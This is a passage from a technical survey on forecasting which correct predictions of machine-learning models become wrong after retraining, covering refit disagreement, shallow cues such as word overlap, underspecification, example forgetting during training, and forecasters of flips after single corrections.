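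In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) tested whether refits can be used to predict the effect of new data. They trained small neural networks to predict people's income (Adult), credit default (Credit) and mortgage decisions (HMDA), and flagged the test cases on which refits disagreed. To imitate a small update, they compared a model trained on 95% of the data with one trained on all of it. For a large update, they trained the first model on only half the data. They did this for an ordinary network and for one designed to estimate its uncertainty better.

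| Dataset and network | Cases flagged | Changed predictions flagged, small update | Changed predictions flagged, large update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 4.7% | 73% | 58% |
| Credit, ordinary | 5.3% | 85% | 47% |
| HMDA, ordinary | 2.1% | 78% | 68% |
| Adult, uncertainty-aware | 12% | 91% | 64% |
| Credit, uncertainty-aware | 10% | 81% | 67% |
| HMDA, uncertainty-aware | 14% | 81% | 44% |

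The flags caught far more changes than random checks would have. With the ordinary network on the income data, the large update changed 5.8% of predictions. The flags covered 4.7% of cases and caught 58% of these changes, so about 72% of the flagged predictions changed. (The mortgage figures for the ordinary network don't fit together. The large update changed 4.2% of predictions, and 68% of that is 2.9%, more than the 2.1% flagged.)

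Recall was lower for the large update in every row, as expected if more new data causes changes that refits on the old data can't show. Even the large update was mild compared with typical language model updates, because the added examples were a random sample of the same kind of data. The study didn't test an update that teaches the model something new.

These results also count changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. Each task has only two possible answers, so every changed prediction is one or the other, and if accuracy stays the same, half of the changes go from right to wrong. The study doesn't report how well the flags work among predictions that were correct before the update.

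Watson-Daniels and colleagues also did not compare disagreement between refits with a network's own uncertainty at the same number of flags, so it is unclear whether the refits were worth the extra computation. The network's own uncertainty was a good guide to unstable predictions in the uncertainty-aware version, but in the ordinary version its usefulness varied between datasets. Prastalo and Jablonka's results on molecules suggest that even one extra refit may help. For a large language model, an extra refit is realistic only for the fine-tuning stage.

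Watson-Daniels and colleagues prove that choosing a refit at random doesn't help developers release a more stable model. All refits from the same random procedure have the same expected number of predictions that change when a given later model replaces them.

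## Reliance on shallow cues

Repeated runs and refits can show that an answer is stable, but they don't show why the model gives it. Consider a task in which a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first:

- "The authors were supported by the tourists." "The tourists supported the authors." (It follows.)
- "The senators were helped by the managers." "The senators helped the managers." (It doesn't.)

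In both pairs, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. A model that answers "follows" whenever this happens gets the first pair right and the second wrong. Word overlap is a shallow cue and isn't what makes the first answer right. We can't tell from a correct answer to the first pair whether the model used the grammar or only the overlap.

Cue reliance can make the margin misleading. Suppose the correct answer to one question leads its rival by 2.0, with the cue contributing 2.5 and everything else −0.5. The correct answer to another question leads by only 1.0, with the cue contributing 0.2. If an update stops the model from using the cue and changes nothing else, the model will get the first question wrong but still answer the second correctly.

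A refit may also switch from one rule to the other. If it switches from grammar to overlap, a correct answer about the senators becomes wrong, but the answer about the authors stays correct because both rules give that answer. Answers should therefore be unstable across refits on examples where the cue misleads. On examples where the cue helps, they should be stable until an update weakens the cue, and may then fail together.

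### One hundred runs of the same training

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs was between 83.6% and 84.8% in every run.

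The researchers then used HANS, a test set built around word overlap, which gives the right answer for some pairs and the wrong one for others. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the 100 runs for five kinds of sentence.

| Sentence type | Example where overlap misleads | Accuracy where overlap helps | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 98–100% | 4–76% |
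| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 72–92% | 12–72% |
| Clause after "unless" or "because" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 81–100% | 14–70% |
| Clause after a verb | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. | 93–100% | 2–42% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 99–100% | 0–4% |

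On prepositional-phrase examples where overlap misleads, accuracy was 76% in the best run and 4% in the worst, so replacing the best run with the worst would lose at least 95% of the correct answers. Where overlap helps, no replacement could lose more than about 2%. Ordinary test accuracy would change by at most 1.2 points in either case.

Correct answers are often unstable where the cue is misleading, but only if different refits use different rules. On misleading passives, all 100 runs were almost always wrong, so there were hardly any correct answers to lose. Correct answers can also be unstable where the cue is helpful, as the conjunctions show.

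All 100 runs answered the same 6,526 of the 9,815 ordinary test pairs correctly. An average run answered about 8,200 correctly, so roughly 79% of its correct answers were also correct in every other run. McCoy and colleagues don't report how many of the less stable pairs had misleading overlap.

Image classifiers show a similar weakness when a cue is misleading. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) trained a network to tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird. Blurring the training photographs changed the prediction for about 70% of those where the background didn't match, but for only 4% to 7% of the others. The test changed the inputs without retraining the model, and it used one dataset and one seed.

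### A choice that training leaves open

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) attributes such results to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. In some tasks a model needs the cue to reach the best test score, but in an underspecified task it can do just as well without the cue, and whether it uses the cue depends partly on chance.

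One experiment used five versions of BERT, pretrained with different seeds and each fine-tuned 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. To measure reliance on gender, the researchers compared each model's similarity scores for "a doctor is walking" paired with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". The difference between the two scores shows how strongly the model associates doctors with women rather than men. They repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences with the share of women in each profession in the United States.

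The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, while their scores on the ordinary test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. Ordinary scores were only weakly correlated with reliance on gender (rank correlation 0.21). The pretraining seed also made a difference. In a separate experiment on MNLI, results on tests of different cues were mostly weakly correlated, so a model that avoids one cue may still rely on another.

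The training data can influence how often runs disagree. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) use a task in which a model turns "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The examples fit two rules, which give different results for more complex sentences: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb. *Sometimes I am a Tree* reports that other sentences in the training data can favor either rule. When the data mixed sentences favoring each rule, many runs did not settle on one, and results on the complex sentences varied between seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which trained 80 seeds per setting, describes the scores as clustering around two levels.

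Refitting a model may be more likely to change which rule it uses than fine-tuning it further. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes research on the 100 BERT models, which found that those relying on overlap and those using grammar lie in separate low-error regions of weight space. Further fine-tuning starts inside one of these regions, so it might tend to stay there, but the research compared finished models and did not follow them through an update.

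Recent experiments have also found large differences between pretraining seeds. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models on facts about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned them to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On test questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other. Only 15 models scored 30% or more, and just 2 of those were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss.

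The fine-tuning seed mattered much less, except for borderline models. In the BERT results, by contrast, changing only the fine-tuning run had large effects. The difference between good and bad models was hard to see in their outputs. Training a bad model to imitate a good one's outputs did not help it generalize after fine-tuning, but training it to match the good model's internal representations did. Matching representations also helped in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small models trained on ordinary text. The study doesn't identify a shallow cue, so it supports the claim about underspecification more than the one about cues.

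Shallow cues affect large commercial models. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports unintended behaviors in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 that often came from accidental patterns in the data used after pretraining. For example, a model may reject a true fact because of how the question is formatted. Outside researchers can't retrain these models to check whether they would learn the same cues again.

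### When the cue weakens

*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) tests how making a cue less reliable affects the answers it had helped a model get right. The researchers added an artificial cue to MNLI and varied the share of training examples in which it matched the right answer.

| Test pairs | Cue agrees in 90% of training examples | Cue agrees in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6% | 84.1% |
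| Cue helps | 97.1% | 90.9% |
| Cue misleads | 61.7% | 78.5% |

If a developer replaced the first model with the second, average accuracy would rise slightly, but between 6.4% and 9.4% of the correct answers that the cue had helped produce would become wrong. Because the task has three possible answers, the cue was still informative at 60%, so this result doesn't show what would happen if the cue disappeared.

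Kumar found an even smaller loss after retraining the bird classifier with extra weight on the photographs that blurring had flagged. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. Accuracy on landbirds over land, where the background helps the classifier, fell only from 99.7% to 97.8%, and accuracy on waterbirds over water barely changed.

Many answers that a shallow cue helps may survive the loss of that cue because the model has also learned the real reason for them. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that bird classifiers that rely heavily on the background still learn to recognize the birds. When the researchers removed the background from the test photographs, accuracy was close to 94% even in the worst group. Losing a cue breaks a correct answer only if the remaining evidence doesn't favor that answer, as in the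 margin example.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested a more drastic intervention, erasing the directions associated with several cues from the internal representations of two language models. BERT's accuracy on SNLI, another set of sentence pairs, fell from 80% to 63%. RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, lost only about 2 points. BERT may have depended more on the cues, but the erasure could also have removed useful information.

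The evidence therefore supports stability while a cue survives better than it supports collective failure afterward.

### Examples that a model keeps forgetting

A model's training history can help find examples that contradict a cue, even if nobody knows what the cue is. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, looked for training examples that a model learned and later got wrong, or never learned. They mostly used models much simpler than BERT, including one that ignores word order.

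In MNLI as a whole, sentence pairs shared 33% of their words on average when the second sentence followed from the first, and 22% otherwise. Among the simplest model's forgettable examples, this pattern reversed, to 26% and 30%. Words such as "not" and "never" were also no longer a sign of contradiction in these examples. They appeared in 31.5% of contradictions and 10.4% of other pairs across MNLI, but in 9.9% of contradictions and 11.5% of other pairs among the forgettable examples.

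The researchers then fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI and afterward on these forgettable examples alone. The second round raised accuracy on HANS from 62.9% to 70.5%, while the same number of random examples raised it only to 63.6%. On PAWS, a test of whether questions with similar words mean the same thing, a similar procedure raised accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8%. The extra training did not help on several other difficult tests, probably because the simple models' forgettable examples contradict only some cues.

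This second round is an update that weakens a cue. It lowered accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs from 84.4% to 83.1%, so at least 1.5% of the correct answers became wrong. Accuracy hardly changed when the second round used random examples instead. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues don't report which answers became wrong or whether those answers had relied on overlap.

Forgettable examples are more useful for finding where a cue misleads a model than where it helps. A model can easily learn the examples that the cue helps it get right and never forget them, so a record of forgetting would not show that they depend on the cue.

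### Detecting cue reliance in one answer

The most direct test of whether a model relies on a shallow cue is to change the cue without changing the right answer, then measure how far the model's probability for its answer falls. Ravuru and Srivastava automated this for text classifiers. They had a language model propose possible cues as short pieces of code, and used statistical tests to keep those associated with a label. They then rewrote examples to remove the cue while preserving the right answer, checking the removal with code and the answer with a second language model.

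Of ten cues in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern raised the odds of a particular label about tenfold, yet neither model relied on it, so a model doesn't necessarily use a strong cue in the data. Reliance also depends on the training method. In *Belief-Sim* (2026), removing a suspected cue changed 11% of a fully fine-tuned Qwen model's answers on one test, but none when the researchers trained only the model's output layer.

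Edits can mislead because they usually change more than the cue. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 6 had changed which answer was correct. Ravuru and Srivastava often removed several cues at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each. Their method also can't find cues that are hard to express in code, such as style.

Removing one cue can also introduce another. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) found that on sentence pairs with 20% to 40% overlap, BERT was right 95% of the time when the second sentence didn't follow from the first, but 65% of the time when it did. Rewriting a pair to reduce overlap may therefore push the model toward "doesn't follow". *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which tests models that locate errors, moves a cue within the same item instead. This avoids some of these problems but works only for cues that can be moved.

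Another approach is to train a second model on only the part of the input that contains the suspected cue, such as the second sentence of each pair. If this model answers an item correctly, the cue may be enough to answer it, but the full model may still use other information. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) edited the first sentences to change the correct answers while keeping the cues in the second sentences, and found that full models still used the first sentences. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on such cues, depending on the task and data.

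A cue-only model can also fail when a cue exists. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes an experiment that put one code word in each sentence of a pair, so that only the combination revealed the answer. A model that saw both sentences could use this cue perfectly, but the cue could not be detected from one sentence alone. Word overlap can't be detected from one sentence either, since it depends on both.

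*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that reasoning models can often answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone, sometimes by using shallow cues and sometimes by working out what the missing question must have been. A correct answer without the question therefore doesn't clearly show that a current model relies on shallow cues. *BenchMarker* (2026) also reports that models are much more accurate on questions they can answer from the options alone, so a signal based on this test might partly measure how easy the question is.

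Attribution methods estimate how much each word or pixel contributed to an answer, and they need no edited examples. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested them on image models trained to rely on planted cues. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know what cue to look for, especially if it was something like a blurred background. They also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a cue when it didn't. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favorable conclusion about some methods, but its evaluation compares models that rely on a cue with models that don't, and an engineer may have only one model. Highlighting individual words may not help detect reliance on word overlap, because that cue is a relation between two sentences.

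All three approaches look for cues in the input, but some behaviors depend on the model's own output. For example, *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes refusals that depend on the first words of the response.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have measured how much individual correct answers rely on a cue, updated the model, and then checked which of those answers flipped. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) comes close. It trained image classifiers that wrongly relied on a small patch. Adding the patch changed the prediction on 33.5% of test images, compared with 1.2% for classifiers trained without it. Further training on at most 200 counterexamples, plus replay of other images, reduced the 33.5% to about 10%. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) also measures cue reliance as a model learns new tasks. It hides the cue and checks how much accuracy changes.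 Both papers report totals and don't test whether individual answers that rely more on a cue are more likely to flip later.

A direct test would be to remove the cue from items that the old model answers correctly and record the margin that remains on each. Researchers would then update the model on data where the cue is less reliable and retest the original items. If cue reliance is a useful signal, the remaining margin should be better than the original margin at predicting which answers become wrong.

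## Forgetting and learning speed during training

A network passes over its training data many times, and it can get an example right on one pass and wrong on the next. These lapses can be recorded during training but aren't visible in the finished model. Each one resembles a small version of a failure after retraining, so the examples that lapsed often might also be the ones that a later update breaks.

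### Counting forgetting events

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often image classifiers forgot examples during training. Each time training draws an example, their program checks whether the network classifies it correctly before updating the network. The program counts a forgetting event if the network classified the example correctly at the previous check but now gets it wrong.

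The table shows four invented examples over eight passes. The last two columns give measures from later studies.

| Example | Result at each pass | Forgetting events | Correct for good from | Share of passes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 0 | pass 2 | 88% |
| B | ✗ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ | 2 | pass 7 | 63% |
| C | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✓ | 0 | pass 8 | 13% |
| D | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | none to count | never | 0% |

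The measures can disagree. B looks more fragile than C when judged by forgetting events, but less fragile when judged by learning speed. Toneva and colleagues rank examples that the network never learns, such as D, as the most forgotten.

Many examples never lapse once the network has learned them. The next table gives the share of examples that never lapsed in any of five runs. It also gives the share of the training set that the researchers could remove, least forgotten examples first, with little or no loss of test accuracy. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels of every digit in the same way.

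| Dataset | Never forgotten in five runs | Removable share |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.7% | 80% |
| Permuted MNIST | 75.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 30% |

On CIFAR-10, removing 35% of the training images in this order lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points, whereas removing random images lowered it quickly. The never-forgotten images are therefore largely redundant, because the network can learn much the same thing from the remaining data. This is a reason to expect them to stay correctly classified after an update, but the experiment measured accuracy on the test set and involved no later update.

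How often an example is forgotten depends more on the example than on chance. The counts from two runs with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.89. When the researchers replaced the real training steps with random ones of similar size, no example was forgotten more than twice. The most forgotten images tended to be unusual or ambiguous, and when the researchers gave 20% of the images random labels, none of those images were in the never-forgotten group.

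Checking an example only when training uses it misses most of its lapses. In *Mistake gating leads to energy and memory efficient continual learning*, Pache and van Rossum (2026) trained a small network on MNIST, one digit at a time, updating it only on digits that it had misclassified at some point. Over five passes, 18.2% of those digits went from correct to incorrect at least once when checked only as training used them. When the researchers checked every digit after every step, some switched between correct and incorrect hundreds of times. Digits that the network had misclassified when training used them switched 216 times on average, compared with 34 for the rest, which is about six times as many (the paper reports about eight). Most of the switching happened early in training. Pache and van Rossum interpret the number of switches as a sign of how close a digit lies to the boundary between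 two classes, although the hardest digits switched less, probably because they stayed on the wrong side.

### Measures that register near misses

A forgetting event registers only a change from correct to incorrect. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use the probability that the model gives the correct label after each pass. If pₑ is that probability after pass e, and there are E passes, they compute

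mean = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ

variability = √((1/E) Σₑ (pₑ − mean)²)

Dataset Cartography defines "confidence" as the mean probability the model gives the correct label across training passes, even if the model's own answer is different. "Variability" is the standard deviation of that probability. Suppose the correct answer to a two-option question gets probabilities of 0.55, 0.95, 0.52 and 0.90 over four passes. The model is right every time, so there are no forgetting events, but the variability is 0.20. A question with probabilities of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96 has a variability of only 0.02.

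Plotting the mean against the variability gives a map of the dataset. Most examples have a high mean and low variability, and these are easy to learn. Those with a low mean and low variability are hard to learn, often because their labels are wrong. Swayamdipta and colleagues call the highly variable ones ambiguous. On WinoGrande, a set of questions about which of two nouns fits a blank, both measures were fairly stable, with an average correlation of at least 0.75 between seeds.

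Ambiguous examples were also the most useful for training. RoBERTa reached 78.7% on WinoGrande after training on the most ambiguous third of the data, compared with 75.5% for a third chosen by forgetting events, 73.3% for a random third and 79.7% for all the data. Selecting by variability may have worked better because counting forgetting events is a coarse measure when fine-tuning makes only a few passes over the data.

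*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduces prediction depth, a related measure that needs no training history. At each layer of a trained image classifier, the method finds the 30 training images whose internal representations are most similar to that of the image being classified, and takes their most common class. The image's prediction depth is the first layer from which this class always matches the network's final answer. For example, if the most common classes at successive layers are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, dog and the final answer is dog, the prediction depth is the fourth of those layers.

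On average, the network reached its final prediction earlier in training for images with a small depth. Depth can also be used on new images without knowing the right answer. When Baldock and colleagues trained 25 networks with different seeds, the depth of a test image in one network predicted how consistently the other 24 agreed on it. This is evidence about refits on held-out inputs, but agreement doesn't guarantee that a prediction stays correct, since some images settled early and consistently on the wrong class. Depth also had a correlation of −0.70 with the margin between the top two logits, so it may add little to that margin, which is easier to compute.

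### Forgetting is mostly temporary

Daga and Ramu checked whether forgetting in fine-tuned image classifiers follows the kind of curve that psychologists have fitted to human memory. In this model, the chance that an image is still correct t passes after the network first learned it is

exp(−λt)

where a larger λ means faster forgetting. They fine-tuned two networks, a convolutional one (ResNet-18) and a transformer (DeiT-Small), on retinal scans and on photographs of 200 bird species.

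The curve fitted badly. Between 55% and 77% of the images never lapsed after the network first got them right, and most of the others lapsed and recovered. Only 0.1% to 0.8% lapsed and stayed incorrect, the one pattern that a falling curve can describe. Among images that lapsed at least once, the curve predicted the results no better than the image's own average. Counting the images that never lapsed as perfect fits would have made the curve appear to explain 52% to 77% of the variation. Two other falling curves did no better in practice.

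Two probabilities describe these images better. At each pass, a correct image had a 2% to 5% chance of lapsing, and an incorrect one had a 47% to 70% chance of recovering. In the long run, the share of passes at which such an image is incorrect is

chance of lapsing / (chance of lapsing + chance of recovering)

which comes to between 3% and 10%. Even an unstable image is therefore correct at more than nine checks out of ten, and comparing two checkpoints will catch only a few of them.

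Unstable images were only moderately consistent from run to run. The rank correlation of λ between two runs of the same network was 0.37 to 0.59, and between the two architectures it was 0.19 to 0.30. A history recorded on the old model is thus likely to be a weaker guide when its replacement has a different architecture. (Daga and Ramu write that earlier studies had not tested whether such scores repeat across runs, but Toneva and colleagues and Swayamdipta and colleagues both had.)

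Drawing images with a higher estimated risk of lapsing more often, up to 28 times as often as others, did not clearly improve test accuracy. However, three runs per setting were too few to detect a gain smaller than about four points.

### Language models between checkpoints

These lapses mostly concern training examples, whereas users rely on answers to questions that the training data may not contain. *Forget Me Not* (2025) reports that image classifiers also start to misclassify some test images they had classified correctly earlier in training, even while test accuracy rises. Both it and *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) found that many of the final errors were on examples the model had classified correctly for much of the run, so the earlier correct answers weren't just lucky guesses at one checkpoint.

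In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in language models. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 mathematics problems, once with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and once with worked solutions. They saved eight checkpoints per run and tested each with one greedy answer per question. The table shows the results for the general 7-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. OlympiadBench and MATH-500 contain competition problems.

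| Benchmark | Correct at the end | Correct at some checkpoint | Solved earlier, wrong at the end | Same, as a share of final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 39.7% | 58.7% | 19.0% | 32% |
| MATH-500 | 73.8% | 89.6% | 15.8% | 60% |
| GPQA | 33.8% | 74.7% | 40.9% | 62% |

Across all the runs, the range is 17% to 75% of final errors. The abstract reports 6.4% to 56.1% "of final errors", but those percentages are shares of all questions.

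The highest figures all come from GPQA, where they mean little. Its questions have four options, and a model that guessed independently at each of the eight checkpoints would be wrong at the end but right at least once before on

0.75 × (1 − 0.75⁷) = 65%

of the questions. No model in the study exceeded that. Lucky guesses matter much less in competition mathematics, but rerun noise still does. Rane's reordered requests changed about 6% of outcomes on such problems without any training, and eight checkpoints give noise several chances to produce one correct answer.

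Li and colleagues' remedy provides better evidence that the models changed. They drew eight answers per problem from each of the eight checkpoints, instead of all 64 from the final one. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose by more than 19 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC and 4 on AIME 2025, all sets of competition problems. If the model's chance of solving each problem had stayed the same between checkpoints, spreading the answers across them would have made no difference, so earlier checkpoints must have been better at some of the problems. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a 19-point gain is about six problems.

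One correct answer in 64 helps a user only if they can recognize it. Taking the most common answer avoids this problem, and spreading the answers over checkpoints made the most common answer more accurate by 7 to 8 points. Spreading answers over checkpoints also worked with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on, so each checkpoint takes little storage.

Li and colleagues also examined 13 public models that other developers had fine-tuned for reasoning, counting the questions each model got wrong after its starting model had answered them correctly. OpenR1-Qwen-7B scored 56.6% on OlympiadBench, up from 42.5% for its starting model, but it got about 22% of the questions its starting model had answered correctly wrong, or 9.2% of all questions. They used changes between checkpoints to recover lost answers, but not to forecast which answers another update would break.

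### From one training run to the next update

A few image experiments come closer to such a forecast. Toneva and colleagues took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with no forgetting events and 5,000 with at least one, and trained a network on the two groups in turn, for 20 passes each. While the network trained on the never-forgotten images, it lost accuracy on the forgettable ones, and the loss was larger than when the researchers split the images at random. While it trained on the forgettable images, it lost very little accuracy on the never-forgotten ones.

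Images that the model had forgotten earlier in training were therefore also forgotten more after later training, but the experiment varied both the images tested and the images used for the update. The model was tested on forgettable images after training on easy ones, and on easy images after training on forgettable ones, so part of the difference may come from the update images. Toneva and colleagues suggest that training on forgettable images helps maintain performance on the others.

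Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, split a dataset into two random halves, trained a network on the first half until it classified every example correctly, and then continued training on the second half alone. The second-split forgetting time of a first-half example is the pass after which the network never again gives that example's original label. Because the network starts the second stage with every first-half example correct, any later error on them is new.

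Slow learning was a poor predictor of early forgetting. In a mixture of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the network learned many of the photographs as slowly as it learned mislabeled examples. But in the second round of training, it quickly forgot the mislabeled examples and retained most of the photographs. Examples from rare subgroups were also slow to learn, but their rarity was only weakly related to when the network forgot them.

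The paper explains the difference with a theoretical analysis that matches the two parts of the flip formula. The second half of the data contains many correctly labeled examples similar to a mislabeled one, so training on them systematically pushes the model's answer on the mislabeled example toward the true label. The second half contains nothing similar to a rare example, so the model's answer on that example drifts only at random and fails much later. The new data keeps supporting the model's answers on difficult examples from common groups.

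However, a model that forgets a wrong label has improved, even though the change looks like a flip from correct to incorrect when that label serves as the answer key. For example, a BERT model trained on film reviews soon stopped giving the wrong label "negative" to "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly." Anyone using past lapses to find fragile behaviors should check the labels first, because many of the examples ranked most fragile will be mislabeled.

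Second-split forgetting time was more stable across seeds than learning time, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.52 respectively. It also depends on the size of the training steps. With a very small learning rate, the network learned the second half of the data without forgetting the first. Forgetting time can't be measured from the original training run alone because it requires an actual update, but measurements from one update could help predict forgetting in the next if the data is similar.

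Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024) ran the closest test on held-out items in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*. They trained ten networks on half of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100 for 100 passes, then on the other half for another 100. For each test image from the first half, they measured learning speed as the share of first-round passes at which the network classified the image correctly. They counted an image as remembered if the network classified it correctly at the end of both rounds. The networks remembered quickly learned images far more often, with a correlation of 0.995.

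That figure overstates how well learning speed predicts flips. It comes from averages over groups of images, which hide the variation between individual images. It also counts images the network never learned as not remembered, though they had no correct answer to lose. Suppose that at the end of the first round, a network gets 450 of 500 quickly learned images right, but only 200 of 500 slow ones. If the second round breaks half of the correct answers in each group, the network remembers 45% of the quick images and 20% of the slow ones. Speed appears to predict forgetting, even though every correct answer was equally likely to be lost.

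Plots of the individual images suggest that slowly learned ones tend to fail soon after the switch, so the correlation is probably not all due to this. The result can also be reconciled with that of Maini and colleagues, whose second round kept teaching the same categories and so helped the networks retain difficult examples. Hacohen and Tuytelaars's second round gave no further training on the old categories unless it included replay. With replay, the networks retained more of the slowly learned images but still lost the slowest ones first. Replaying only images learned at a medium speed raised average accuracy on both halves from 69.0% to 71.5% when there was room to store 4% of the data.

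None of these experiments compares training history with the finished model's margin as a predictor of flips. The two overlap, since Toneva and colleagues found that the examples their network forgot most often were also those it got wrong by the widest margins. The best evidence that history adds information is the chemistry experiment by Feng and colleagues. Among examples with equal current loss, those more familiar to the base model were better protected, but the experiment did not count flips.

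For language models, the margin is also more practical than learning speed. Measuring learning speed requires repeated passes over the same data, so Hacohen and Tuytelaars's method can't be used when a model sees each example only once. For held-out behaviors, an engineer can test saved checkpoints instead, but testing eight checkpoints takes eight times as much compute as testing the finished model once, and outside users rarely have access to the checkpoints.

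## Forecasting forgetting from what the update teaches

Margin, consistency and training history each rank the old model's correct answers the same way regardless of what the update teaches. Researchers can test how much that matters by updating one model many times, on different material each time, and comparing which answers become wrong.

### Correcting one error at a time

Jin and Ren did this with very small updates, including the correction about public relations described earlier. They used BART0 and two sizes of FLAN-T5, language models with 0.4 to 3 billion parameters, and collected questions that each model got wrong. For each question, they trained a fresh copy of the model on the correct answer, usually for 30 steps, then retested that copy on 3,600 examples from 36 tasks in the model's earlier training. The original model had answered about half of these examples correctly.

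The forecaster must predict, for each pair of a correction and a correct old answer, whether the answer will flip. Jin and Ren score the forecasts by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Flips made up only 1% to 10% of the examples, so flagging every example would score between 2% and 18%.

Their baseline predicts that an old example will fail if earlier corrections broke it more than a set number of times. It doesn't use the new correction, so it predicts the same failures every time.

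The logit-based forecaster uses the spillover that broke the weight-loss answer. It replaces the expensive kernel with a similarity score that a small trained model computes from the two texts:

predicted logit change on the old example = similarity × logit change on the corrected question

The method forecasts a flip if the predicted change makes a wrong answer score higher than the correct one. Developers can use it only after making the correction, because it needs the corrected question's new logits.

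The representation-based forecaster doesn't need them. An encoder turns each example into a list of numbers, h, and the forecast is

probability of a flip = σ(h(old) · h(new) + b)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and b is the log odds that earlier corrections broke the old example. If 5 of 100 corrections broke it, b is log(5 / 95), or −2.94, which by itself gives a 5% chance. If the product of the two lists adds 2, the chance rises to 28%.

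The table gives the F1 scores on new corrections, including some made with LoRA add-ons.

| Model and part trained | Past flips only | Logit-based | Representation-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, output layer | 63.0 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| BART0, all weights | 55.8 | 57.2 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, output layer | 60.0 | 61.1 | 67.8 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, all weights | 48.4 | 40.9 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | 43.9 | 36.5 | 48.7 |
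| FLAN-T5 3B, output layer | 63.6 | 55.1 | 65.9 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA | 41.4 | 31.4 | 43.0 |

Taking the correction into account improved the forecasts, but by much less on FLAN-T5 than on BART0. Most of the predictive power came from an example's record of past flips. On FLAN-T5, the logit-based forecaster usually did worse than forecasting from that record alone, probably because its similarity score is too simple to reproduce the real kernel.

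The encoder's advantage also shrank on unfamiliar tasks. Jin and Ren trained the forecasters on corrections from some of BART0's tasks and tested them on corrections from others. The representation-based forecaster fell from 75.1 on familiar tasks to 50.1 on unfamiliar ones, while the baseline fell from 60.5 to 46.2. Without the term b, the representation-based forecaster scored only 34.9 on unfamiliar tasks. Most of what carried over to these tasks was therefore information about which old examples are easily forgotten.

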